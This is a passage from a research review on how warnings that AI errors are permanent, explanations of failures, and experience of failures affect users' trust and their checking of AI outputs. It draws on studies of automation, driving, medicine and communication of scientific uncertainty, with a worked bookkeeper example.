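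Participants who were told that the unconfident AI was right more often than its confidence levels suggested trusted its predictions less on average than those who were not told (4.4 against 5.0). Their disuse rate was not significantly lower either, although the information was a reason to use the AI more. They seem to have heard that something was wrong with the AI and trusted it less without working out what the fault implied. For the well-calibrated AI, the information made no significant difference.

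The bookkeeper would make a similar mistake if she took the irreducible-error message to mean that errors are frequent.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Li and colleagues combined the description with feedback on each practice answer, so some of the effect may have come from seeing the AI fail, which the next section covers. They also ran the two experiments one after the other, rather than randomly assigning people to receive the information or not.

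### Explanations of why AI makes errors

Two studies tested explanations of how AI systems come to make errors, although neither told people that the errors were permanent.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) showed people a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that lower taxes for companies and high earners benefit everyone. In their first experiment, with 603 people in the United States, one group saw ChatGPT's standard warning after the article. Before the article, another group read a 174-word passage on why AI output can be biased or false, including the statement that AI algorithms "are unable to distinguish between accurate and inaccurate information when generating content". Of the experiments in this section, this one came closest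 to describing error as built into the system.

The standard warning had no significant effect on trust in AI-generated information or on how far people agreed with the article's claims. The longer explanation reduced trust but not agreement with the claims. In a second experiment, with 620 people and a longer explanation, trust also fell, and the small drop in agreement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

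After reading the article, some people in the second experiment learned that much of its evidence was incorrect and read a short account of the main criticisms of the theory. This correction reduced their agreement, though not significantly more than the explanation did. Only people who received both the explanation and the correction agreed with the claims about as little as people who had never read them.

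Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers of the explanation became more sceptical but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. A notice that an AI system's errors cannot be eliminated wouldn't give readers the knowledge to find them either.

Spearing and colleagues also had one group read a passage about the strengths of AI, which said that safeguards allow its information to become "increasingly accurate and trustworthy". The passage resembled an improvement message but had no detectable effect on trust. The call-centre experiment in the previous section produced a much larger change by showing people an algorithm's errors shrinking, so a general assurance of progress may have little effect without a record to support it.

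*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual warning with more detailed information about health chatbots. 500 US adults looked at five sample conversations between a user and a chatbot. The comparison group saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The others first read a set of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. Some sets covered risks specific to health, and some began with an explanation of how chatbots work, including the role of probability in generating text.

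The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. Explaining how chatbots work made no clear further difference (*p* = 0.07). The cards also did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions. Average confidence was 3.85 among people who saw the cards and 3.97 in the comparison group.

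The cards' effects differed with how much people knew about AI. In the comparison group, people who knew less about AI trusted it more, and the cards reduced trust most among people with less knowledge. But only people who knew more about AI became more confident in their decisions after reading the cards. Zhou and colleagues tested many such differences as an exploratory exercise, so some may be due to chance. The study also didn't measure whether anyone relied on the right answers or checked the wrong ones, so it is unclear whether higher confidence would have been an improvement.

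### Warnings about particular uses and failures

Zhou and colleagues also asked how comfortable people felt using a chatbot rather than an ordinary web search for five health-related tasks. The cards reduced people's preference for chatbots for answering medical questions and for help in living with a condition or impairment, but had no clear effect on it for lifestyle advice or emotional companionship.

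In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues found a clearer distinction between high and low stakes. They analysed answers from 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had not been to university. Some watched a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw the lesson as images, and a control group saw neither. On a five-point scale, their average intention to ask ChatGPT in higher-risk situations was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. The lesson had no effect on their intention to ask in lower-risk situations.

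Among these studies, this result comes closest to selective vigilance, because caution increased only where a mistake would be more serious. However, Ayre and colleagues measured whether people intended to ask ChatGPT, not whether they would check its answers. Avoiding ChatGPT for serious questions is sensible if people ask a doctor instead, but less so if they ask nobody.

Providers can also warn people about the particular mistakes that a system makes. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, set out three principles for such warnings. A description should help people decide whether to rely on the AI and how to correct it, be short and memorable, and focus on behaviour that is common or has serious consequences. Blanchard and colleagues report that descriptions of this kind improved both people's ability to find errors and their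 reliance on the AI in three domains.

The bookkeeper's contracts show why this should work better than a general warning. Suppose 10 of the assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong, and 8 of those errors are among the 100 answers that come from tables.

| | Answers | Wrong answers | Error rate | Average saving from a $10 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From tables | 100 | 8 | 8% | $32 |
| From ordinary text | 900 | 2 | 0.2% | $0.89 |
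| All answers | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | $4 |

The savings assume, as before, that a check catches 80% of errors and that each error costs $500. A bookkeeper who knows only the overall error rate has no reason to check any answers, because each check would save less than it costs. If she learns that the assistant often misreads tables, she can check those 100 answers for $1,000 and avoid about $3,200 in losses.

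In their review, Blanchard and colleagues similarly find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they examined. Information about where an AI tends to fail looks more promising to them, and their main example is Cabrera and colleagues' study. On general warnings, the review draws on the studies by Kıyak, Spearing and Bo and their colleagues, so it doesn't add independent evidence to theirs.

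Other evidence in the review suggests that people rely less on wrong answers when the AI cites its sources, which makes the answers easier to check. Explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that compared how carefully people examine AI answers on risky and less risky subjects. Ayre and colleagues compared the two levels of risk, but only for people's intentions to ask questions.

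### Repetition

Users may eventually stop noticing a warning that appears beside every answer. Psychologists call this habituation, and engineers call it "alarm fatigue" when operators learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. If 1% of an assistant's answers are wrong, a permanent warning appears next to 99 right answers for every wrong one. The wording also never changes, so a user who stops reading it misses no new information.

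This account is plausible, but the experiments on AI warnings hardly test it. Bo and colleagues say alarm fatigue is possible and suggest that a fixed disclaimer may work best for new or occasional users, but their participants saw only four pieces of advice. The computer science students saw a reminder in every reply, but only during one assignment. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, the benefit of the warning showed no sign of fading over 85 samples, but the study took about 14 minutes and participants read the warning only once, at the start. None of these studies shows how people respond to seeing the same warning every working day for a year.

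*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes a small study that shows how hard it is to measure whether people have learned to ignore disclaimers. 52 people read short texts about finance, health and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the bottom or not included, and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Its position made no significant difference. Texts about AI with a banner at the top averaged 3.11 out of 5, which Todkar interprets as a sign that people had learned to ignore banners. But AI texts with no disclaimer averaged 3.12, so the ratings can't have measured attention to a disclaimer.

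A better test would record whether users notice a warning in their first week and again some months later, and whether they check fewer answers over time. It would also need a group without the warning, since people may check less simply because they have become used to the assistant.

### Candour

A warning could also fail by making the provider look honest. People tend to believe someone who admits a weakness, especially when the admission seems to be against their interests, so users might trust the assistant's answers more after reading that some are wrong. Todkar reports comments of this kind, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

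Research on advertising and sales gives the idea some support. Blanchard and colleagues cite Isaac and Grayson (2017), who found that people who think about a seller's persuasion tactics can find the seller more credible if the tactic seems credible. But Blanchard and colleagues add that nobody has studied whether users see an AI system's disclaimers as credible or manipulative.

The experiments in this section give little evidence that admitting an AI's flaws raises trust on average. Trust fell after Zhou and colleagues' risk cards, after Spearing and colleagues' explanation of AI errors, and when Li and colleagues told people that an AI misjudged its own accuracy. ChatGPT's standard warning had no significant effect on trust. Some people may still have trusted the AI more because it seemed honest, while a larger number trusted it less.

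The standard warning may be too common to count as an admission. If most chatbots show nearly the same warning, users can't use it to tell an honest company from a dishonest one, and they may suspect that lawyers wrote it. A statement that some errors will never go away is rarer and less flattering to the product, so it could affect the provider's credibility more.

Whether that would be harmful depends on what users come to trust. If the bookkeeper concludes that the provider is honest, she may take its advice about tables more seriously and check them, but she may check less if she also concludes that an honest provider's assistant must be accurate. A questionnaire would have to measure trust in the provider's honesty and in the assistant's accuracy separately, because a single trust score could rise in both cases.

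## Being told about failures compared with experiencing them

People who use an AI assistant for long enough will see it fail, whatever warning they read at the start. The brief experiments on warnings show little about how a warning affects people's reaction to a later failure. Automation researchers have studied this more closely by comparing operators who were only told that a machine could fail with operators who also saw it fail, and by following drivers for weeks after telling them what a car's assistance system couldn't do.

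### The expectation of perfection

Many people expect a machine to work almost flawlessly until they see it make mistakes. Researchers call this expectation the "perfect automation schema". In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students decided whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

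A large loss of trust after one error can be reasonable. Suppose the bookkeeper thinks there is a 90% chance that her new assistant is nearly perfect, with 1 wrong answer in 1,000, and a 10% chance that it is poor, with 1 in 10. Overall, she expects about 1.1% of its answers to be wrong. When she sees a wrong answer, the probability that the assistant is poor rises to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 92%

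and the error rate she expects rises to about 9%. If she had instead known for certain that the error rate was 1.1%, the same wrong answer would have given her no reason to change her mind. Her trust is fragile in the first case because it depends on the assistant being one of the nearly perfect ones.

Telling people that an assistant's errors cannot be eliminated removes only part of this fragility, because they can still believe the assistant is nearly perfect. People who had thought it was perfect should therefore lose less trust after the first failure, but the message should make little difference to people who already expected some errors.

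People may also refuse to accept errors that they know to be unavoidable. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people judged from three grades whether a student had earned honours. Participants could use a simple rule, that a student with two or more A's had earned honours, which was right 70% of the time. Some also read that most people can't do better than 70% and that those who try do a lot worse. This is close to being told that errors cannot be eliminated, although it concerned human judgment as well as the rule. Most people still departed from the rule and scored lower than if they had always followed it. They departed from it more when they received feedback, perhaps because each visible error tempted them to try to beat the rule.

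### Explaining why an aid might err

Dzindolet and colleagues found that an explanation could prevent the loss of trust. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust. The explanation therefore helped students who had a good aid but harmed those who had a bad one. The notice described in the first section makes users warier of every answer, right or wrong, whereas this explanation seems to have made students less wary, also without regard to whether the aid was right.

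An explanation could have this effect by making errors seem limited to a known weakness. If the bookkeeper knows that her assistant has trouble with tables, she can see it misread one and still trust what it reports from ordinary text. That is sensible if nearly all the errors come from tables. But if the assistant also misreads ordinary text, she may excuse the errors she sees in tables and fail to look for errors in the text.

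Telling users that "some errors will always remain" might work as an excuse in the same way. The message can make an error less surprising, but unlike a good explanation, it can't help the user predict where the next one will occur. The bookkeeper might then dismiss a serious mistake as inevitable, which is the danger Einhorn saw in accepting error. Attribution theory suggests that the message would instead reduce trust, because people lose more trust when they believe the cause of an error will last. The message may also be too vague for anyone to accept as an explanation.

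No published experiment seems to have compared simply telling people that an AI system's errors are inherent with explaining what causes them. Such an experiment would need to test both a good system and a poor one, because a statement that raises trust equally in both has not helped people judge either.

### Warned operators who had never seen a failure

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning alone with a warning followed by real failures. The researchers trained 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid's work by opening readings of tank levels and gas flows, each of which disappeared after ten seconds. They did two smaller tasks at the same time.

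The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of them. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter's feedback made them aware of both misses. Everyone then ran the system for 100 minutes, with 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

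| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before a repair | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups were very small, and the figures for the first fault without an alarm seem to represent 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. Even so, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.01). The warning may have had some effect that the experiment couldn't show, since every group received it, but it didn't prepare most students for the first missed alarm. Experiencing one real failure seems to have prepared them better, because the two groups performed about equally well by the second missed alarm.

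The students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had seen. Those who had seen missed alarms watched more closely for faults without alarms, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which some trainees saw wrong diagnoses instead. These trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard that failures were possible, but they didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

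Bahner and colleagues regard this as desirable, because people should distrust the function that fails, not the whole machine. It also means training must include every important type of failure. A bookkeeper who has caught her AI assistant inventing a payment term might check payment terms more carefully but still not notice when it leaves out a penalty clause.

Checking didn't always catch the error, either. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. In the terms of the first section, *d*, the chance that a check catches the error, was below 1.

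*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. The spacecraft experiments are a little more encouraging, since practice that included failures did improve monitoring. But the review also finds that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A bookkeeper with forty contracts due by five o'clock may already know that the assistant makes mistakes, in which case she would learn nothing new from a notice and would still be short of time.

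### Drivers who knew the limits in advance

Warnings have worked better in cars, where researchers could describe the situations in which a system fails. Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front, but its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) examined how the first description of such a system affects drivers over time. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral dissertation, reports a similar experiment with 51 people. They drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

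All the drivers had the same system, but they read different descriptions of it. One group read a correct account of its limits, another read an account that left out its problems, and a third read about problems that never occurred.

Trust grew steadily among the drivers given a correct description of the system, even though they experienced its failures. Trust started lower among those whose description listed too many problems, but it also grew. Among those whose description left out the problems, trust fell throughout the experiment. The dissertation concludes that failures need not reduce trust if people know about them beforehand.

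The drivers' behaviour is more informative than their trust. They had a visual task to do while driving, and the researchers recorded how much of it they did from moment to moment. A driver who expects trouble should watch the road and do less of the task. Correctly informed drivers did this when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers who hadn't read about the limits did so only after experiencing the problem once.

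This is good evidence that a statement can produce selective vigilance before the first failure. But the description listed situations that drivers could recognise on the road, while a message that errors cannot be eliminated does not.

The effect of reading also faded. Drivers tended to forget limits they had read about but never met, and by the second drive they were already less alert to them. In the simulator, forgetting a problem that didn't exist was harmless. A second study, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, suggests that people forget real limits too. Fifteen drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust rose until the fifth drive, after about 3.5 hours at the wheel, and then levelled off, but they tended to forget the limits they hadn't encountered.

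The dissertation recommends periodic reminders, perhaps on the car's display. It also suggests that excessive warnings are not a serious concern, because they lowered trust only at first. But trust may have recovered partly because drivers forgot the warnings, and forgetting is more worrying when the problem is real but rare.

### A reason or a rehearsal

Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, measured trust repeatedly while people rode in a simulated self-driving car. In two experiments, the car malfunctioned halfway through the drive for some participants. In the second experiment, some people learned before the drive that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could disrupt the sensors and make the car stop safely. This group also experienced a malfunction during practice. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it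 malfunctioned.

The group that had received both an explanation and a rehearsal had no significant dip in trust after the malfunction, while the less informed group did. This comparison can't show whether the explanation or the rehearsal helped. The first experiment gives some evidence, because everyone in it had experienced a malfunction in practice without learning the reason. The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale for the people whose car malfunctioned.

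| Preparation | Before the malfunction | Just after | At the next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal without a reason (first experiment, 16 people) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Neither (second experiment, 11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Reason and rehearsal (second experiment, 12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

When people rehearsed without being given an explanation, their trust fell about as much as it did with no preparation. This suggests that the explanation was mainly what protected trust, or that people need both the explanation and the rehearsal. The comparison is rough because it draws on two experiments with slightly different procedures and small groups. The explanation also had no significant effect on trust before the drive, so the provider of a system like this one might lose little trust by being frank about its errors.

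Trust returned to its earlier level by the next measurement in every group, so the explanation prevented only a temporary loss. But people who can switch to another product may leave before their trust recovers.

Kraus and colleagues measured trust, but people's understanding of a system may matter more for safety. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that drivers' understanding of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not.

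### What people learn from experience

Experience can also teach people to trust a system too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. All the radiologists saw the run of correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much that run contributed to the drop in accuracy.

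The bookkeeper faces a similar problem, because any error she doesn't notice looks to her like a correct answer. In the spacecraft experiment, the experimenter told students about the alarms they had missed. An assistant that misreads a contract gives no such feedback, so its record may look better to the user than it is.

The same number of errors can also leave people with different impressions. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images labelled by an AI. Some saw no errors. The rest saw one, which came first, last or at a random point, and was either severe or mild. Trust depended on the timing and severity of the error as well as on accuracy. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by arranging for a session to end well.

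Seeing failures can also make people generally wary. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested with 234 participants whether a debugging exercise, in which people critically examined an AI system's performance, would help them judge the system more accurately. People relied on the system less, but not more appropriately. The researchers suspect that early exposure to the system's weaknesses put people off.

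Results were better when people could compare the system's performance with their own. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, participants sorted mammograms or judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from an algorithm they knew was right 70% of the time. Training and summary feedback let them learn how well they did on their own. A typical participant was right about 95% of the time on the easier images and 52% on the harder ones. Participants generally ignored the algorithm when the task was easy and relied on it when the task was hard. More chances to learn about the algorithm led them to rely on it more, but also to experiment with it and check its recommendations.

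Using the algorithm only for the hard images is the right strategy. If half the images are easy, a person who does this will be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for someone who always works alone and 70% for someone who always follows the algorithm. Participants knew that the algorithm would keep making errors, but they still used it and still thought for themselves. They had learned when they needed it, which a notice about its errors could not have taught them.

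### Errors in generated diagrams

Most of this research concerned alarms, cars and systems that give one piece of advice at a time. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 US participants first watched it attempt ten diagrams and saw one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

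For each new diagram, a computer drew a random price. Participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, and the others did neither. This meant that participants did best by bidding what using the tool was worth to them. Someone who expects the tool to succeed 90% of the time, and doesn't mind risk, should bid $0.45.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid justified by the success rate seen |
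|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People who saw more errors bid less, as Anthis and colleagues had predicted. But between one error and five, the average bid fell by only $0.06, while the justified bid in the last column, a rough benchmark, fell by $0.20. People who had seen a fairly reliable tool undervalued it most. They had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do it, or they may have disliked the gamble. The experiment had no group that saw a perfect record, so it can't show whether the first error reduces trust more than later ones.

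Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more than errors on complex ones, because a tool that fails at easy tasks seems harder to predict. Average bids were $0.23 after errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not significant. But people's expectations of how useful AI would be fell more after errors on easy tasks. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after seeing five errors on easy tasks than after five on hard ones.

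They suggest that trust depends on how clearly users can see where the tool fails, even if it fails in places where a person wouldn't. In this experiment, errors fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, so both patterns were easy to spot. If this is right, a bookkeeper could work comfortably with an assistant that summarises difficult clauses well but miscopies simple dates, as long as she knows it does this. Anthis and colleagues propose testing this by using less obvious error patterns and telling some people what the pattern is.

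### Physicians with 20 hours of training

A 20-hour course can tell people far more about AI errors than a notice can. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed such a course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

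Physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the error-free group. If the errors had no effect on the three cases where the recommendations were error-free, accuracy on the flawed ones would have been about 62%, so the physicians seem to have reached the right diagnosis in most cases where the AI was wrong.

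The trial shows that 20 hours of instruction, including practice in criticism, didn't make physicians immune to errors in the AI's advice. It doesn't show that the training failed, because it randomised the errors and not the training. All 44 physicians had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done much worse. The comparison also combines two effects, because physicians given flawed recommendations both got bad advice and missed the good advice that the others received. Separating these effects would require a group with no AI advice.

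### Whether a statement can replace experience

Users need to be told about rare errors before they can learn to look for them, because experience reveals these errors too slowly. Suppose that 1% of the assistant's answers are wrong and that the bookkeeper checks one answer in ten, catching 80% of the errors in those she checks. The chance that she discovers an error in an answer is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.0008, so she will find one error in every 1,250 answers on average and accept about a dozen wrong answers in the meantime.

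Only the detailed statements in this section did well at getting people to watch for failures. The students who heard that their aid could fail mostly overlooked its first missed alarm, while the drivers who had read about particular limits watched for them from the start. Detailed statements also seem better at softening the reaction to a later failure, judging by the drivers whose trust continued to grow and the people who knew why their car might stop. Telling people that "some errors will always remain" is closer to what the students heard. It might still soften the reaction to a failure, as the explanation in the soldier-spotting studies did, but if it didn't also make people check, they would be calmer about errors without getting better at finding them.

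A provider could tell users that errors cannot be eliminated and also let them experience a few. New users might start with ten practice contracts that contain two planted mistakes, such as a misread table and a missing penalty clause, and then see which they had missed. The spacecraft experiments suggest including each important type of error, and the debugging experiment suggests measuring whether people become better at spotting errors or only more suspicious. Since drivers forgot the limits they never encountered, the assistant would need to repeat the exercise periodically.

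## Messages about irreducible uncertainty in climate, weather and health

Climate scientists, weather forecasters and health officials often have to tell people that some uncertainty will remain however much experts learn. Researchers have tested how such statements affect trust and, less often, behaviour. One experiment, on sea levels, probably comes closest to testing the effect of telling people that errors cannot be eliminated, although it changed several things at once.

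### Sea levels

In 2013, Lauren Howe and colleagues told a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults that scientists expected the oceans to rise about 4 feet in the next 100 years. One group read only this estimate. A second also read that the rise could be as much as 7 feet, and a third that it could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* reports that the full range raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, compared with the estimate alone. Adding only the worst case to the estimate did not raise trust.

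Half of the respondents also read that nobody could measure the full damage, because storm surge could "make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways". This removed the benefit of the range. Stanford News reports that high trust was 4.9 points lower after the storm statement than with the estimate alone. Giesbrecht, in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts*, explains that the statement lowered trust only among people who had read the full range. If the 4.9-point figure is for that group, the statement lowered their high trust by 12.8 points.

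With six groups of about 196 people, a difference of 4.9 points could easily be due to chance. Howe and colleagues concluded that the statement cancelled the gain, which is a safer conclusion than that it left scientists worse off.

Besides admitting uncertainty, the statement described a new and more frightening danger. In the wording Giesbrecht gives, storms would become more intense, with surges as high as 20 feet along hundreds of miles of coast and sudden floods in cities. One of the researchers adds in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that readers learned of damage farther inland. Either this danger or the limit to what scientists can predict could have lowered readers' trust. According to Giesbrecht, the researchers suspected that the statement drew attention to the worst case.

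The statement also said only that nobody could put limits on the uncertainty, not that the uncertainty was permanent. A fair die will always be unpredictable, but anyone can state the odds of rolling a six. An AI provider could likewise say that between 1 and 3 answers in 100 are wrong and that it doesn't expect the figure to reach zero. "Some errors will always remain" sets no limits, so it is more like the storm statement than the range. If the sea-level result applies to AI, admitting that errors are permanent may do less harm than giving no limits on how many there are.

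The finding may not apply to the bookkeeper, because the respondents read one prediction about the distant future and had no decision to make. She uses her assistant every day and can see whether it saves time, so a single sentence should affect her trust less than it affects the trust of someone who has nothing else to judge by.

### Numbers and words

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, compared ways of admitting the same uncertainty. They ran four experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure about unemployment, tigers or global warming. One group saw only the figure, for example that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead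 of the range, a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

| Average rating | Figure only | Figure and range | Figure and statement in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

In this experiment, the range had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the people behind it, while the statement in words lowered both. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and a statement in words lowered it by 0.55. A range hardly changed trust in the people behind the figure, but a statement in words lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations.

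The researchers intended the words and the range to convey the same uncertainty, but the words made the figure seem much less certain. Readers who saw only the words may have imagined a wider range. An exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment suggests that perceived uncertainty accounts for the whole effect on trust. The bookkeeper's notice could work similarly if she assumes that permanent errors are frequent. A stated error rate would limit how much she could overestimate their frequency.

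People may not know how to interpret uncertainty expressed in numbers. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* points out that the size of the uncertainty should affect how accurate people think a number is. A user who doesn't know whether 3 wrong answers in 100 is good or bad may need a comparison, such as how often a human clerk gets the same task wrong.

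A very mild admission of uncertainty can also seem harmless because readers don't notice it. Adding the word "estimated" did not lower trust, but it didn't make the figure seem less certain either. In the BBC experiment, by contrast, readers of a live news story noticed the uncertainty when an unemployment rate of 3.9% came with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, and their trust did not measurably change.

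All these figures described the past or present, and better data could have made them more precise. The experiments therefore show how to state an amount of uncertainty, but not how people respond when they learn that it will never shrink.

Who admits the uncertainty may also matter. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study by Jensen in which people trusted scientists more when news stories attributed the doubts to the scientists who had done the research. In a related study, however, people trusted the medical profession more when outside researchers raised the doubts. The review also reports that a source tends to lose more credibility when half the experts assert something and half deny it than when they all agree that it is uncertain. AI developers could have this problem, because their researchers differ in emphasis on whether hallucinations can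 be eliminated.

### Believers and doubters

Admitting uncertainty can also affect people in opposite ways. For *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries, McDowell and colleagues asked 600 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Each person then read either that mRNA vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, or that they were not. Some versions added that the evidence was uncertain and explained why. A second experiment, with 1,001 people, used the same design with messages about changes in extreme weather.

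Admitting uncertainty lowered people's trust in the information and its source when the evidence matched what they already believed, and raised it when the evidence contradicted their beliefs. People on both sides of each issue received evidence for and against their view, so the researchers could show that the effect depended on whether the evidence matched a person's view and not on which side the person took.

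Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern when they compared people with positive and negative attitudes to immigration. Dries and colleagues suggest that the messages in that earlier study weren't controversial enough to reveal one.

If the same pattern held for AI, a provider's admission that its assistant will always make some errors would lower trust among enthusiasts and raise it among sceptics, who would feel that the provider agreed with them. A study that reported only the average might then find no effect, because the two changes could cancel out. The admission could make trust more accurate if enthusiasts trust the assistant too much and sceptics too little. But sceptics might not use the assistant any more than before. In both experiments, the effects on trust seemed to be independent of the effects on people's later beliefs, so a sceptic can think better of a source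 and still doubt what it says.

### Forecasts that turn out wrong

The studies above measured trust before anyone could see whether the information was wrong. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) measured trust during a long series of forecasts, some of them poor, and recorded what people did. Psychology students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and could spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't buy salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. They received real money if they managed their budget well.

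The best strategy follows the same rule as checking an AI's answers. Salt always prevents the loss, so *d* is 1, and it is worth buying when the chance of frost is above $1,000/$6,000, or about 17%.

In the first experiment, LeClerc analysed the decisions of 284 students over 120 simulated nights. One group saw only the temperature forecast. Two others also saw the chance of frost, one as a percentage and the other as a number of days in 100. A fourth group saw the temperature forecast and a recommendation from a decision aid that applied the 17% rule. The forecasts were off by an average of about 3°F for half of the nights and about 6.5°F for the other half. Some students had the better forecasts first and others had them second. The table shows how much more the students' decisions cost per night, on average, than the best possible decisions.

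| What students saw | Better forecasts, seen first | Worse forecasts, seen second | Worse forecasts, seen first | Better forecasts, seen second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | $453 | $179 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | $382 | $169 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | $452 | $165 |
| Temperature and days in 100 | $89 | $320 | $400 | $165 |

Among students who had the better forecasts first, those who saw the odds made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, and their decisions worsened less when the forecasts became worse. They also trusted the forecasts more, with average ratings on a five-point scale of 2.58 when the odds were given as percentages and 2.82 when they were given as days in 100, compared with 2.14 for students who saw only the temperature.

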